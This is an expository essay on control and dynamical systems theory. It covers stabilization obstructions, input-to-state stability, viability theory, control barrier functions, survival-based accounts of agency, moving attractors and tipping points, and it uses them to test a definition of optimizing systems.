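Bhat and Bernstein (2000), in *A topological obstruction to continuous global stabilization of rotational motion*, prove that no continuous feedback can make rest in one orientation asymptotically stable for a rotating body from every starting state. If it could, and we tracked the body's orientation from rest in every possible starting orientation, ignoring its velocity, the whole set of orientations would shrink continuously to a single point. For a body on a fixed axle, the orientations form a circle because a full turn brings the body back to where it started, and a circle can't shrink to a point within itself without breaking. The orientations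 of a freely rotating body form a three-dimensional space that can't shrink to a point either. Adding memory to the controller doesn't help if the memory also changes continuously.

The theorem allows every starting state to converge to an equilibrium that isn't stable. Bhat and Bernstein give the example θ′ = sin²(θ/2), which is the runner on the circular track at half speed. The theorem also allows a basin that contains almost every state. The damped pendulum settles at the bottom from every state except rest in the upright position and the paths that lead to it, which have zero area. Flint's definition requires a broad basin, not one that contains every possible state, so the theorem excludes very little from it.

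Some controllers seem to get round the theorem. Let θ be the angle of a body on an axle and ω its angular velocity, with

θ′ = ω, ω′ = −kθ − cω,

where k and c are positive. On paper, every start converges to θ = 0. But θ = 4π is the same orientation as θ = 0. If the body is at rest there and the controller's angle reads 4π, the body makes at least two full turns to get back to where it was. Bhat and Bernstein call this *unwinding*. Controllers for freely rotating bodies can do the same, because they often use quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe each orientation in two different ways. Two published controllers of this kind were supposed to be globally stable, but Bhat and Bernstein point out that each leaves the system with two equilibria.

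Whether the unwinding body is an optimizing system depends on what counts as its state. If the state includes the number of turns on the controller's counter, the target is a single point that attracts every state. If the state includes only the body's orientation and velocity, the same state can lead to different motions, so the body doesn't follow a fixed rule.

### A cart that can't move sideways

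By Brockett's condition, if a continuous feedback makes the target at x = 0, u = 0 asymptotically stable, then for every small enough vector p, some state and input near the target satisfy f(x, u) = p.

The reason is that the attractor survives a weak persistent disturbance. If a small constant p is subtracted from the controlled system's velocity, a trapping region around the target remains a trapping region. A continuous velocity rule that points inward all around such a region must have an equilibrium inside it. At that equilibrium, the controlled system's original velocity is exactly p. The controller must therefore be able to cancel a weak steady push from any direction.

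A wheeled robot or shopping cart fails this test. Let (x, y) be its position and θ its heading, and let the inputs be its forward speed v and its turning rate w:

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = w.

To cancel a sideways push when the heading is near zero, the cart would need v cos θ = 0 and v sin θ = p. Since cos θ isn't zero, v must be zero, which makes the sideways velocity zero too, so the cart can't cancel the push. Yet it can reach any position and heading by turning, driving straight and turning again. Continuous feedback therefore cannot always make a target an attractor, even when the system can reach that target from everywhere.

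A system can also meet Brockett's condition and still have no continuous stabilizing feedback. In Sontag's example, the state z is a complex number, the input u is real, and z′ = z²u. To move the state towards zero, the input must be negative at z = 1 and positive at z = −1. A continuous feedback must therefore be zero somewhere on any path from 1 to −1 that avoids z = 0, and the system would stop there. Jean-Michel Coron published a stronger condition in 1990, which this system fails. When the state goes once around an attracting point in the plane, its velocity also rotates once, but z²u rotates twice if the input is never zero.

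In *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021), Kvalheim and Koditschek extended Brockett's condition from single points to target sets with a nonzero *Euler characteristic*, a whole number that depends on a set's shape (1 for a point, 2 for the surface of a sphere and 0 for a circle). They also derived a condition for keeping a system away from dangerous states. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) develops similar conditions for a common method of doing so.

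Targets with Euler characteristic zero really can behave differently. Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability*, adapt an example from Mansouri:

x₁′ = u₁, x₂′ = u₂, x₃′ = (x₂u₁ − x₁u₂) exp(x₃²).

This system is closely related to the cart, but in other coordinates. When u₁ and u₂ are both zero, x₃′ is zero too, so the controller can't cancel a push along x₃ alone. Therefore no continuous feedback can make any single point asymptotically stable, but a simple one makes the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1, x₃ = 0 asymptotically stable from every start off the x₃ axis. As with Flint's tree, the target is robust only because it contains many states. Each state on the circle is at rest, and where the system stops depends on where it began.

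Jongeneel and colleagues also explain how a system with inputs of fixed size can fail Brockett's condition and still be stabilized. Suppose x′ = u and u must always have length 1. The velocity can never be small, so the system fails the condition. But the input −x/|x|, which jumps only at the target, moves the state straight to zero, where it arrives after a time |x| and stays. For systems with such jumps, they replace Brockett's condition with the requirement that the system be able to move in every direction near a target with nonzero Euler characteristic. Brockett's standard example, which is the cart in other coordinates, fails this condition too, so feedback that jumps only at the target can't stabilize it.

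Most machines' inputs set forces, not velocities. Kvalheim (2026), in *Stabilizability of first-order dynamics in second-order systems*, asks when such a machine can imitate a prescribed rule for its velocity. The theorems apply to compact configuration spaces, such as a sphere. If the controller can apply force in every direction, the machine can imitate any smooth rule, and with strong enough feedback each of the machine's motions approaches one of the rule's paths exponentially fast. If the controller can't apply force in some directions and the space has nonzero Euler characteristic, the machine can imitate almost no smooth rule, and none with finitely many equilibria.

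### Jumps, clocks and memory

Discontinuous feedback can stabilize many systems that continuous feedback cannot. In 1997 Francis Clarke, Yuri Ledyaev, Sontag and Andrei Subbotin proved that if a system can be steered to its target from every starting state without large detours, then some feedback rule, possibly discontinuous, can do the same. The controller measures the state, holds the resulting input for a short time and then measures again.

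Discontinuous feedback can be sensitive to measurement errors. In the system z′ = z²u, the state moves along circles through the origin. The obvious feedback takes the shorter way round to the origin, which is clockwise from the right half of an upper circle and anticlockwise from the left. If the state is just left of the top but the controller measures it as just right, the controller moves it clockwise, back towards the top. If errors keep putting the measured state on the wrong side of the top, the true state can stay near the top for ever.

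Holding each decision for longer solves this. Suppose the state moves at speed 1 and the measurement errors are smaller than e. If the controller holds its decision for longer than 2e, a wrong decision carries the state over the top and more than e beyond it, where the next measurement can't be on the wrong side. Sontag gives a general theorem of this kind, in which the controller must measure often enough to keep the system stable, but not so often that errors cause it to dither.

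Ledyaev and Sontag also showed that a system has a feedback that tolerates small errors, however often it measures, exactly when the system has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function. If the input also enters the system linearly, Artstein's theorem gives a feedback that is continuous everywhere except possibly at the target. For these systems, allowing jumps elsewhere therefore makes no new targets reachable if the feedback must tolerate small errors at any measuring rate. Jongeneel and colleagues similarly remark that systems with no continuous feedback typically have no robust discontinuous feedback either.

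A feedback can instead depend on time as well as the state. Sontag and Héctor Sussmann showed in 1980 that a continuous feedback of this type can stabilize any one-dimensional system that some input can bring to its target. If two continuous feedbacks each fail on a short range of states, and blending them shifts this range, the controller can move the range slowly towards the target, so that states behind it can follow, and then quickly back, so that the feedback pushes each state the wrong way only briefly. Coron proved in 1992 that time-varying feedbacks can also stabilize a large class of systems that stand still without input, including the cart.

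If such a feedback is smooth and periodic in time, Malkin's theorem on total stability applies, and the cart stays near its target under weak disturbances. But under a steady sideways push, no feedback can give the cart a resting state with a heading near zero, so it has to keep manoeuvring to stay where it is.

*Hybrid* feedback combines continuous motion with a memory that changes in jumps. For example, a controller that turns a body on an axle to a chosen angle can remember which way the body is turning and change direction only when the remaining turn appears to exceed 190 degrees. Measurement errors below 10 degrees then can't make it switch back and forth, but the body sometimes takes the longer way round. Near the halfway point, the direction it takes depends on its history, as the state does in the cusp. Ledyaev and Sontag proved in 1997 that hybrid controllers can stabilize every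 system covered by the theorem on jumps. Their controller runs an internal model of the system and resets it when the measurements differ too much from the prediction.

### Disturbances of any size

Malkin's theorem covers disturbances that are small enough, but an engineer may also need to know what a large one does. Let u now stand for a disturbance instead of an input that the controller chooses. For x′ = −x + u, the answer is simple:

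|x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + (the largest |u| so far).

The effect of the starting point dies out, and the final error is no larger than the disturbance. The system

x′ = −x + xu

is identical when u = 0. Under a constant disturbance below 1 it still converges to exactly zero, which looks even better. But if u = 2 the rule becomes x′ = x. A state that starts at 0.001 passes 1,000 after about 14 units of time and keeps growing.

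Sontag gives a worse example, x′ = −x + (x² + 1)u. Without disturbance, it also converges from every starting state. With a constant disturbance u = 1, a state that starts at zero reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time. Even a disturbance that fades away can make the state grow without limit. With u = 1/√(2t + 2), the state that starts at √2 follows x = √(2t + 2).

This equation arises from ordinary control design. To stabilize x′ = x + (x² + 1)u, an engineer might choose the input u = −2x/(x² + 1), which leaves x′ = −x. Any error in the input is then multiplied by x² + 1, which produces the runaway system. Subtracting a further x from the input gives x′ = −2x − x³ when there is no error, and the cubic term dominates when x is large. A constant error of 1 then moves the resting point from 0 to only about 0.57. The two designs have the same target and basin but respond differently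 to disturbances.

Sontag defined the missing property in another paper of 1989. A system is *input-to-state stable* if

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖)

for every start and every bounded disturbance, where ‖u‖ is the largest size of the disturbance. The term β increases with the starting distance and falls to zero over time. The function γ starts at zero and increases with the size of the disturbance. In a linear system both terms are proportional to the quantities they depend on. The general definition allows curved relations, so that the property doesn't disappear when one measures the state on a different scale.

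Sontag and Yuan Wang proved in 1995 that a system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a smooth function V, zero at the target, positive elsewhere and arbitrarily large far away, that satisfies

V′ ≤ −α(|x|) + σ(|u|),

where α and σ start at zero and increase without limit. V may rise near the target while the disturbance acts, but it has to fall whenever the state is far enough away. For x′ = −x + u and V = x²/2, the rate is −x² + xu, which is at most −x²/2 + u²/2.

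This property defines "despite perturbations" exactly and as a matter of degree. The earlier sections had to allow a tolerance around the target, and γ gives a sufficient tolerance for each size of disturbance. But the definition doesn't require γ to be small. For example, the system x′ = −0.001x + u is input-to-state stable, although a constant disturbance of u = 1 moves its resting point from 0 to 1,000.

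Input-to-state stability is also too strict for some systems that tolerate brief disturbances well. In x′ = −arctan x + u, the speed of return never reaches π/2, so a constant disturbance of π/2 drives the state to infinity. *Integral input-to-state stability* is a weaker property that bounds the effect of a disturbance using a total accumulated over time instead of its largest value. This system has the weaker property. So does x′ = −x + xu, where a disturbance with a bounded total can multiply the state only by a bounded factor.

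### Joining stable systems

Input-to-state stability helps to predict when two stable systems become unstable together, as Ashby had warned they might. If one input-to-state stable system drives another and receives nothing back, the pair is always input-to-state stable. If each drives the other, Zhong-Ping Jiang, Laurent Praly and Andrew Teel's *small-gain theorem* gives a sufficient condition for the pair to be stable, roughly that a disturbance shrinks on its way round the loop.

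Take the earlier pair of variables that push each other, now with an adjustable strength c:

x′ = −x + cy, y′ = −y + cx.

Each variable multiplies a steady input from the other by c, so a disturbance comes back multiplied by c². If c is 2, as before, it returns four times as large, so the pair is unstable. If c is ½, it returns a quarter as large and the pair is stable. The condition is exact in this example, because the pair is stable exactly when c is between −1 and 1.

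Sontag uses a one-way connection to stop a satellite from tumbling about all three axes with only two pairs of jets. In suitable units, its angular velocities obey

x₁′ = x₂x₃, x₂′ = u₁, x₃′ = u₂.

No jet acts directly on x₁. The feedback

u₁ = −x₁ − x₂ − x₂x₃, u₂ = −x₃ + x₁² + 2x₁x₂x₃

makes the two combinations x₁ + x₂ and x₃ − x₁² decay exponentially, whatever x₁ does. They act on x₁ as fading disturbances. What remains of its rule is x₁′ = −x₁³, which dominates when x₁ is large, so x₁ also goes to zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem about rotating bodies, because the feedback stops the rotation without choosing the final orientation.

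### Gradient descent with errors

Gradient descent often relies on an estimated slope. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) studies this problem for controllers that learn without a model of the system they control. *Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stability of Perturbed Gradient Flows* (Cui, Jiang and Sontag, 2023) proves that continuous gradient descent ends up in a small neighbourhood of the optimum if the errors are small enough and the objective meets suitable conditions. The result covers ordinary gradient descent and two common variants, the natural gradient and Newton's method.

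Their main application is the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard problem in which a controller has to balance the size of the error against the effort of correcting it. A one-dimensional case shows why the errors have to be small. Take x′ = u with the feedback u = −kx, start at x = 1, and let the cost be ∫(x² + u²) dt. The cost works out as (1 + k²)/(2k), which is lowest at k = 1. Descending its slope with a constant error d gives

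k′ = 1/(2k²) − ½ + d.

If the constant error d is 0.1, k settles at about 1.12, and if d is 0.4, it settles at about 2.24. The slope of the cost never exceeds ½, however large k is, so a constant error of ½ or more makes k grow forever. This limit cannot be inferred from the width of the basin, because without errors every positive starting value of k leads to the optimum.

*Perturbed Gradient Descent Algorithms are Small-Disturbance Input-to-State Stable* (2025), by the same three researchers and Richard Braatz, extends the result to algorithms that move in steps, like the square-root program. *Small-Covariance Noise-to-State Stability of Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies a similar idea to gradient descent with random noise.

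## Goals of staying within limits, 1991 onward

The controllers in the last section bring a system to a target. Other goals, such as not hitting a wall, only require a system to stay within limits. A commenter on Flint's essay described a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, and that doesn't try to restore the position if something disturbs it. The target set is then identical to the basin. Flint's definition excludes this AI because it requires the basin to be larger than the target set, and the commenter saw no good reason for that.

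Elsewhere in the comments, Flint suggested measuring the degree of optimization by the size of the target set relative to the basin. By this measure, a rock in a box scores zero because the two sets are equal. The chess-keeping AI also scores zero, even if it keeps every person and pet away from the board.

### Nagumo's condition

Let K be a closed set of permitted states for a system x′ = f(x). Aubin (2018), in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*, calls K *viable* if at least one path from each state in K stays in K, and *invariant* if every path does. Mitio Nagumo found the test for viability in 1942. If f is continuous and no path runs off to infinity in finite time, K is viable exactly when the velocity at each state in K is tangent to K or points into it. More exactly, a velocity v passes the test at x if

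lim inf (distance from x + τv to K)/τ = 0 as τ falls to zero.

Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi independently introduced this definition of a permitted direction in the 1930s. It also works at corners. *Temporal viability regulation for control affine systems* (2018) points out that the test matters only on the boundary of K, because every direction is permitted at an interior state.

If K is the set where a smooth function h is at least zero, the usual test for whether the state stays in K is that ∇h · f ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. This shortcut fails if h is flat at the boundary. With x′ = 1 and h = −x³, the permitted states are those with x ≤ 0. The rate of change of h is −3x², which is zero at the boundary, so the system passes the test even though the state crosses the boundary and leaves K.

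Viability and invariance differ only if more than one path can start from the same state. Under x′ = 3x^(2/3), a system that starts at zero can stay there, but it can also follow x = t³. The set {0} is therefore viable but not invariant. Aubin notes that the viability of a set K depends only on the rule inside K, while its invariance also depends on the rule outside K.

Nagumo's condition is weaker than the one for a trapping region because it lets paths run along the boundary. The frictionless weight on a spring, for example, never leaves the disc x² + y² ≤ 1 if it starts there. But if its friction becomes even slightly negative, its swings grow and it leaves. A system can therefore stay within limits for ever even though an arbitrarily small change to its dynamics can make it leave.

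### A car and a wall

Jean-Pierre Aubin's *viability theory*, which he set out in a 1991 book of that name, deals with systems that have more than one possible future. If a controller can choose an input u, the *viability kernel* of K contains the states from which some course of action keeps the system in K for ever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, write it as

Viab(K) = {x ∈ K : for some choice of u over time, the path from x stays in K for all t ≥ 0}.

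Suppose that a car has position x and speed v, and that it must not pass a wall at x = 1. It can accelerate or brake at a rate of at most 1:

x′ = v, v′ = u, with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

Stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/2, so the car is safe only if v²/2 ≤ 1 − x, or

v ≤ √(2(1 − x)).

At x = 0 the highest safe speed is about 1.41. At 1.5 the car can't stop before x = 1.125, although it hasn't broken any limit yet. A car at exactly the highest safe speed has to brake fully all the way, and its path follows the edge of the kernel until it stops at the wall. If its brakes are 1 per cent weaker than the driver thinks, it stops at about x = 1.01.

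In Flint's definition, the basin is larger than the target set, but here the successful starting states are only part of the permitted set, because some permitted states already make a crash unavoidable. The kernel also depends on the inputs being chosen well. If the car had to stay safe under every possible input between −1 and 1, no starting state would be safe, because constant acceleration toward the wall would eventually take the car past it.

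Inside the kernel, the car can move freely as long as it brakes in time, even driving back and forth forever without settling into a cycle. Viability theory also studies *capture basins*, which contain the states from which a system can reach a target in finite time. If the target is to stop exactly at the wall without having passed it, the capture basin equals the viability kernel. So the set of successful starting states doesn't show whether a driver wants to park at the wall or only to avoid hitting it.

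A system can converge to a target only if it can stay there. The car, for instance, can't settle at x = 0.5 with a speed of 1, because that speed carries it away from that position. In *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem*, Aubin (1987) proves a general result of this kind for sets of states that change over time and lead the system to a target.

One can also find an attractor by computing the viability kernel of a trapping region with time reversed. This kernel consists of the states whose whole past lies in the region, which is Conley's attracting set. In *Viability Theory* (2011), Aubin and colleagues compute such a kernel for the Lorenz system and prove that it contains the Lorenz attractor.

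### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* does for staying within a safe set what a control Lyapunov function does for converging, as *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) explains. Let the safe set be the states where h ≥ 0, and write ḣ for the rate at which h changes. The controller has to pick an input for which

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = γh for some γ > 0, then h can't fall faster than exponentially, so a system that starts with a positive margin never uses it all up.

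For the car, the distance to the wall won't do as h, because its rate of change is −v, which the controller can't alter at once. A better choice for a car moving forwards is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, h = 1 − x − v²/2. (If the car is moving away from the wall, h is simply 1 − x.) Then ḣ = −v(1 + u), and the condition becomes

u ≤ γh/v − 1.

At x = 0 and v = 1, the margin h is ½. With γ = 1 the car has to brake at half strength or more, but with γ = 4 it may still accelerate fully. When h reaches zero, the car has to brake fully, whatever γ is.

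An older version of the condition required ḣ ≥ 0, so the margin could never shrink and the car would have had to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016, a corrected version of a 2015 conference paper), Xu, Tabuada and colleagues explain that the newer condition protects only the safe set itself, not every smaller set inside it.

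A goal of staying within limits can be combined with a goal of converging to a target. In adaptive cruise control, for example, a car should reach a set speed but must keep a minimum distance from the car in front. At each moment, the controller solves a small optimization problem that strictly requires the minimum distance but allows progress towards the set speed to be sacrificed. If a slower car appears, the controller gives up the set speed for as long as the two goals conflict. An earlier method used a variant of Sontag's formula to satisfy both goals at once, so it had no solution when they conflicted.

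### When the safe set attracts

Xu and colleagues also show that a barrier function can make the safe set an attractor. Suppose ḣ ≥ −α(h) holds throughout an open region containing the safe set. Outside the safe set, h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h must rise. The function V that is zero on the safe set and −h outside it is then a Lyapunov function, so the safe set is asymptotically stable if it is bounded. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same property for controllers that lack exact state information.

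The frictionless spring shows why the condition has to hold outside too. With h = 1 − x² − y², ḣ is always zero. This satisfies the condition inside the disc but not outside it, and if a push moves the weight out of the disc, the weight never returns.

Xu and colleagues also state the result for unbounded safe sets, provided that every path exists for all time. This isn't quite enough. Take

x′ = 2, y′ = y,

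with the limit y ≤ 0 and h = −ye^(−x). Then ḣ = −h everywhere, so h meets the condition with α(h) = h. But a state that starts at y = 1 moves away from the safe set exponentially, even as h rises towards zero. To exclude such cases, −h has to stay between two increasing functions of the distance from the safe set. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) proves attraction for compact safe sets and adds an assumption for others. It covers systems like the car, where the input affects position only by way of speed.

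Like other attractors, an attracting safe set needs a tolerance under persistent disturbances. Xu and colleagues note that if the disturbance is small enough, a slightly larger set remains asymptotically stable. However, the system may then settle just outside its limit.

Limited inputs can make attraction impossible. Outside the car's viability kernel, h is negative and the condition requires braking harder than 1, which the car can't do, so it will crash from any such state short of the wall. Keeping some braking in reserve can make a smaller safe set attract. If the driver plans to use only 80 per cent of the brakes, the highest permitted speed at x = 0 falls from 1.41 to 1.26. A car pushed up to 1.35 there can brake fully and return to the stricter limit by about x = 0.56.

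*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) constructs an attracting set for discrete-time linear systems. It starts with a set in which the controller can keep the state despite an artificial disturbance, then shrinks that set by a fixed factor. The spare control effort makes the smaller set attract every state in the larger one, but the controller has to intervene more often.

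A goal of staying within a safe set can satisfy Flint's definition if the system is attracted to that set and the set is small relative to its basin. The chess-keeping AI still doesn't qualify, because it never puts the pieces back. It might qualify if the target were instead the states in which nothing threatens the board. If the AI pushes an approaching hand away, many states in which the board is threatened lead to a smaller set in which it isn't. But reaching that smaller set is a means of keeping the pieces still, and an AI that could block a hand at the last moment might not need to reach it.

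### Survival as the basic goal

Some theories of agency treat staying alive as the basic goal and derive other goals from it. Ashby had already defined adaptive behaviour as keeping essential variables within limits, but neither his definition nor the viability kernel determines those limits. In Aubin's theory, the modeller supplies them as the set K. In 2014, Xabier Barandiaran and Matthew Egbert published a model in which the limits follow from the dynamics of a simulated metabolism that can move towards food. They also distinguished a viable region from a *precarious* one, where the organism will die unless its surroundings change. They wanted an organism to be able to fail and recover, which is impossible if the only distinction is between alive and dead.

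A simpler equation shows the difference. Let x be the amount of working metabolism, with

x′ = x(x − a)(1 − x),

where the threshold a is lower when food is plentiful. Above a the organism recovers to 1, and below a it declines to 0. If a is 0.5, an organism at 0.3 is dying, but it can still recover by moving to a place where a is 0.1. It has about 4.5 units of time to get there before x falls below 0.1.

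The threshold is the boundary between two basins, so nobody has to specify a target in advance. But the dynamics has attractors at both 0 (death) and 1 (life), and the definition of an attractor gives no reason to call one the goal and the other a failure. The usual reply is that at 0 there is no organism left to benefit or be harmed. This is reasonable, but it relies on what the states are and not only on the dynamics.

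López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object in *A Matter of Time* that returning to an attractor is too permissive a test of agency. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all be stable, but a thermostat gets its function from a user or designer, whereas a cell's norms come from its own organization. They define goal-directedness as "viability-biased maintenance". For agency, they also require that the system adjust its interactions with its environment in anticipation of what may happen.

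Requiring only survival doesn't exclude the flame, which melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if it gets too small. The equation for x could describe either a flame or an organism. Barandiaran and Rama therefore also require an organism to produce its own parts, and they base norms on how those parts depend on one another. The heart's function is to pump blood at a suitable rate because the other organs need this to keep working, and they keep the heart working. A heart that always returns to a fatally slow rate is therefore stable but faulty, like Bedau's stuck thermostat, except that the standard comes from the rest of the body instead of a user.

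Animals also do many things that don't help them survive. Barandiaran and Rama allow behaviour to have its own norms. They compare a habit to a river that deepens its bed as it flows, because each repetition makes the next more likely. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a large network of mutually supporting habits has its own conditions for continuing. Particular goals are short-lived attractors within this network, and convergence on them serves to keep the whole network going. The account is harder to apply to Pacific salmon, because they die after swimming upstream to spawn and their habits end too.

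These theories handle the chess-keeping AI no better than Flint's definition does. The AI's goal is to keep something within limits, but the AI doesn't depend on the chess set for its existence, so the goal would count as its designer's. Someone who thinks the AI plainly has a goal will take this as a reason to reject survival as the basis of all goals. A defender can reply that the theories explain where an organism's own standards come from, and that machines can have standards that come from their designers.

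López-Díaz and Gershenson raise a further problem for any fixed set of limits, which is that living things can change which variables matter to them, for instance by developing new ways of sensing or acting. This also changes the conditions for their survival. To define a viability kernel, the modeller must first choose a state space and a set K. The modeller can include later possibilities as extra variables, but only those they can already list.

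## Moving targets and vanishing attractors, 1994 onward

In Sontag's example, the dog is trying to reach a cat that sits still. If the cat runs, the dog has no fixed state to converge to, and the usual definitions of an attractor don't apply. Since the 1990s, mathematicians have defined attractors that move. With these, a system can fail in a new way, by not keeping up with the attractor even though the attractor never disappears.

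### A pursuer that never catches up

Let the target be at position ct, and suppose that the pursuer moves at a speed proportional to the gap:

x′ = −k(x − ct), with k > 0.

The solutions are

x(t) = ct − c/k + Ce^(−kt),

where C depends on the starting point. Every path converges to ct − c/k, which trails the target by c/k. If a cat runs at 6 metres per second and k is 2 per second, the dog ends up 3 metres behind it, running at exactly the cat's speed. This *tracking lag* can't close, because the dog would stand still if the gap were zero.

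It is not obvious what to call the target here. The cat's position is the natural answer, but the dog never gets there. The dog does converge to the point 3 metres behind the cat, but few people would call that point its goal. The equation doesn't settle the matter, because one can also write it as

x′ = c − k(x − (ct − c/k)),

which describes a dog that matches the cat's speed and deliberately follows 3 metres behind. The two dogs differ only if the cat changes its speed. If it stops, the first dog reaches it and the second stops 3 metres short. To identify the target, one therefore needs to know how the pursuer would respond to other movements of the target.

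It helps to describe the whole system, as Flint insists. If the state includes both animals' positions, the states in which the dog is 3 metres behind the cat form a fixed line, and the pair returns to this line after either animal is pushed. The target set can then be all states in which the dog is within, say, 4 metres of the cat, which fits the 1943 definition of a goal as a definite correlation with another object. But the tolerance has to be at least c/k, and if the cat keeps accelerating, with position ½at², the lag grows roughly as at/k, so no fixed tolerance is enough.

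Including the target in the state works only if the model has a rule for the target's motion. When something outside the model moves the target, the rule for the remaining variables changes with time.

### Forward and pullback attraction

When a system's rule changes with time, its present state depends on when it started as well as on how long it has been running. Here φ(t, s)x is the state at time t of a system that was at x at time s. *Forward attraction* describes how this state behaves as t increases without limit and s stays fixed. *Pullback attraction* describes how it behaves at a fixed t as s moves back into the past without limit.

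A *pullback attractor* is a family of closed and bounded sets A(t), one for each moment, that the dynamics carries into one another. For every bounded set B of starting states, it must satisfy

distance from φ(t, s)B to A(t) → 0 as s → −∞.

*Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* (2025) uses this definition, and *Tracking nonautonomous attractors in singularly perturbed systems of ODEs* (2024) also requires the family to be the smallest that qualifies. Peter Kloeden and Martin Rasmussen's 2011 book *Nonautonomous Dynamical Systems* covers both kinds of attraction.

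For the dog, the pullback attractor at each time t is the single point ct − c/k. Forward attraction doesn't single out this path, because all the dog's possible paths converge to one another, so each of them is a forward attractor. *Forward and Pullback Dynamics of Nonautonomous Integrodifference Equations* (2022) notes that forward attractors need not be unique.

A pullback attractor may also say nothing about the future. Take

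x′ = 2tx,

whose path from x at time s is xe^(t² − s²). At any fixed t, this goes to zero as the start recedes into the past, so zero is the pullback attractor. But after t = 0, every path that isn't at zero runs away from it. With x′ = −2tx the opposite happens: every path converges to zero in the future, but zero is not a pullback attractor. *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) calls the lack of forward attraction a key drawback of the pullback theory. Flint's definition concerns where a system will go, so it requires forward attraction. A pullback attractor describes where a system with a long history is now.

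Freezing the rule at each moment and finding its ordinary attractor cannot always replace these definitions. *Intraseasonal atmospheric variability under climate trends* gives an example, using a three-variable model of the atmosphere that Edward Lorenz introduced in 1984. The model's parameter F represents the temperature contrast between the equator and the pole. With F held at 1.99, about 98 per cent of random starts settle into a steady state and the rest into a cycle. When F varies with the seasons and declines over the long term, it reaches 1.99 in July of year 150, but by then every path is near the cycle.

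The theory of attractors for systems with noise came first. *Attractors for random dynamical systems* (Crauel and Flandoli, 1994) gave a criterion for such a system to have a *random attractor*, which is a pullback attractor for each possible history of the noise. The paper applied the criterion to equations for fluid flow, among others. A simpler example is x′ = −x with added noise. If two copies start at different points but receive the same noise, the gap between them shrinks as e^(−t), so the random attractor is a single moving point. Crauel and Flandoli later proved that the random attractor of the double well with noise is also a single moving point, which crosses from one well to the other whenever the noise is strong enough to push it over the barrier. A system can therefore stay on its random attractor forever without staying near any particular target.

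### Three kinds of tipping

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) classifies the ways a system can abruptly leave an attractor. The paper's reference point is the *quasi-static attractor*, the attractor the system would have if its parameters stopped changing.

- *Bifurcation-induced tipping* happens when a parameter passes a value at which the quasi-static attractor disappears or loses stability, as at the folds of the cusp.
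- *Noise-induced tipping* happens when random fluctuations push the system away from an attractor that is still there.
- *Rate-induced tipping* happens when the attractor moves too fast for the system to follow.

Their simplest example of rate-induced tipping is

x′ = (x + λ)² − μ, with λ′ = r and μ > 0.

For any fixed λ there is an attractor at −λ − √μ and a repeller at −λ + √μ. As λ rises, both move downwards at speed r. The distance between them never changes, and neither does the attractor's rate of return after a small push. Now let y = x + λ, which measures position relative to the moving pair. Then

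y′ = y² − μ + r.

This has equilibria at ±√(μ − r) if r is below μ, and none if r is above μ. With μ = 1 and r = 0.9, a system that starts on the quasi-static attractor settles about 0.68 behind it. With r = 1.1, the system falls further and further behind and reaches infinity after about 9 units of time, even though the quasi-static attractor exists throughout. The critical rate is lower for a system that starts close to the repeller. For example, a system that starts at y = 0.5 tips once r exceeds 0.75.

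In the moving coordinates, r acts as a steady push. The attractor at y = −√μ can withstand a push of at most μ, so the critical rate equals the intensity of attraction. Ashwin and colleagues also give a linear estimate of the lag, the attractor's speed divided by the return rate, which here is r/(2√μ). By this estimate, the lag would not reach the repeller until r = 4μ. This overestimates the critical rate fourfold because the pull towards the attractor weakens with distance. In the dog example, the pull grows with distance, so the dog can follow at any speed, but a real dog has a top speed and would lose a faster cat.

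A wide basin doesn't prevent rate-induced tipping. Ashwin and colleagues describe a system with one fast and one slow variable. Its only equilibrium attracts every state as long as the parameter λ is fixed, whatever its value. But if λ rises faster than a certain rate, about 0.97 in the limit where the fast variable is very fast, the system breaks away from its equilibrium. They compare this to the "compost-bomb" instability, in which soil that warms too quickly suddenly heats up.

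All three kinds of tipping can occur in one simple model of the Earth's temperature, in which less ice makes the planet reflect less sunlight. A slow decline in sunlight makes the warm state disappear, noise can push the temperature out of that state, and the reflectivity parameters can shift too fast for the temperature to follow the moving equilibrium. The temperature returns to that equilibrium if a rate constant for the shift is 0.18 per year, but not if it is 0.19.

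*Rate-induced tipping from periodic attractors* (2017) considers moving cycles, where a system may follow the cycle or tip, depending on its position in the cycle when the change occurs.

### Critical slowing down

As a system approaches a fold, the slope of the rate approaches zero, so the system recovers more and more slowly from small pushes. This is called *critical slowing down*. In the last example with λ fixed, the return rate is 2√μ and the fold is at μ = 0. If μ falls from 1 to 0.01, the return rate and the distance to the edge of the basin both fall from 2 to 0.2.

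When recovery is slower, the effect of each random push lasts longer, so the effects accumulate. For weak noise, the variance is proportional to 1/(2√μ), so it rises tenfold over the same change in μ. The *autocorrelation*, here the correlation between the system's state at one moment and its state one time unit later, rises from about 0.14 to 0.82. An observer could in principle detect both increases without knowing the system's equations.

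Ashwin and colleagues point out that noise-induced and rate-induced tipping don't require any loss of stability, so either can happen without this warning. In their example, the quasi-static attractor's return rate stays at 2√μ however large r is. If r rises gradually, the recovery rate in the moving coordinates, 2√(μ − r), does fall to zero, but no such decline precedes a sudden jump in r.

### Tests in a lake and in yeast

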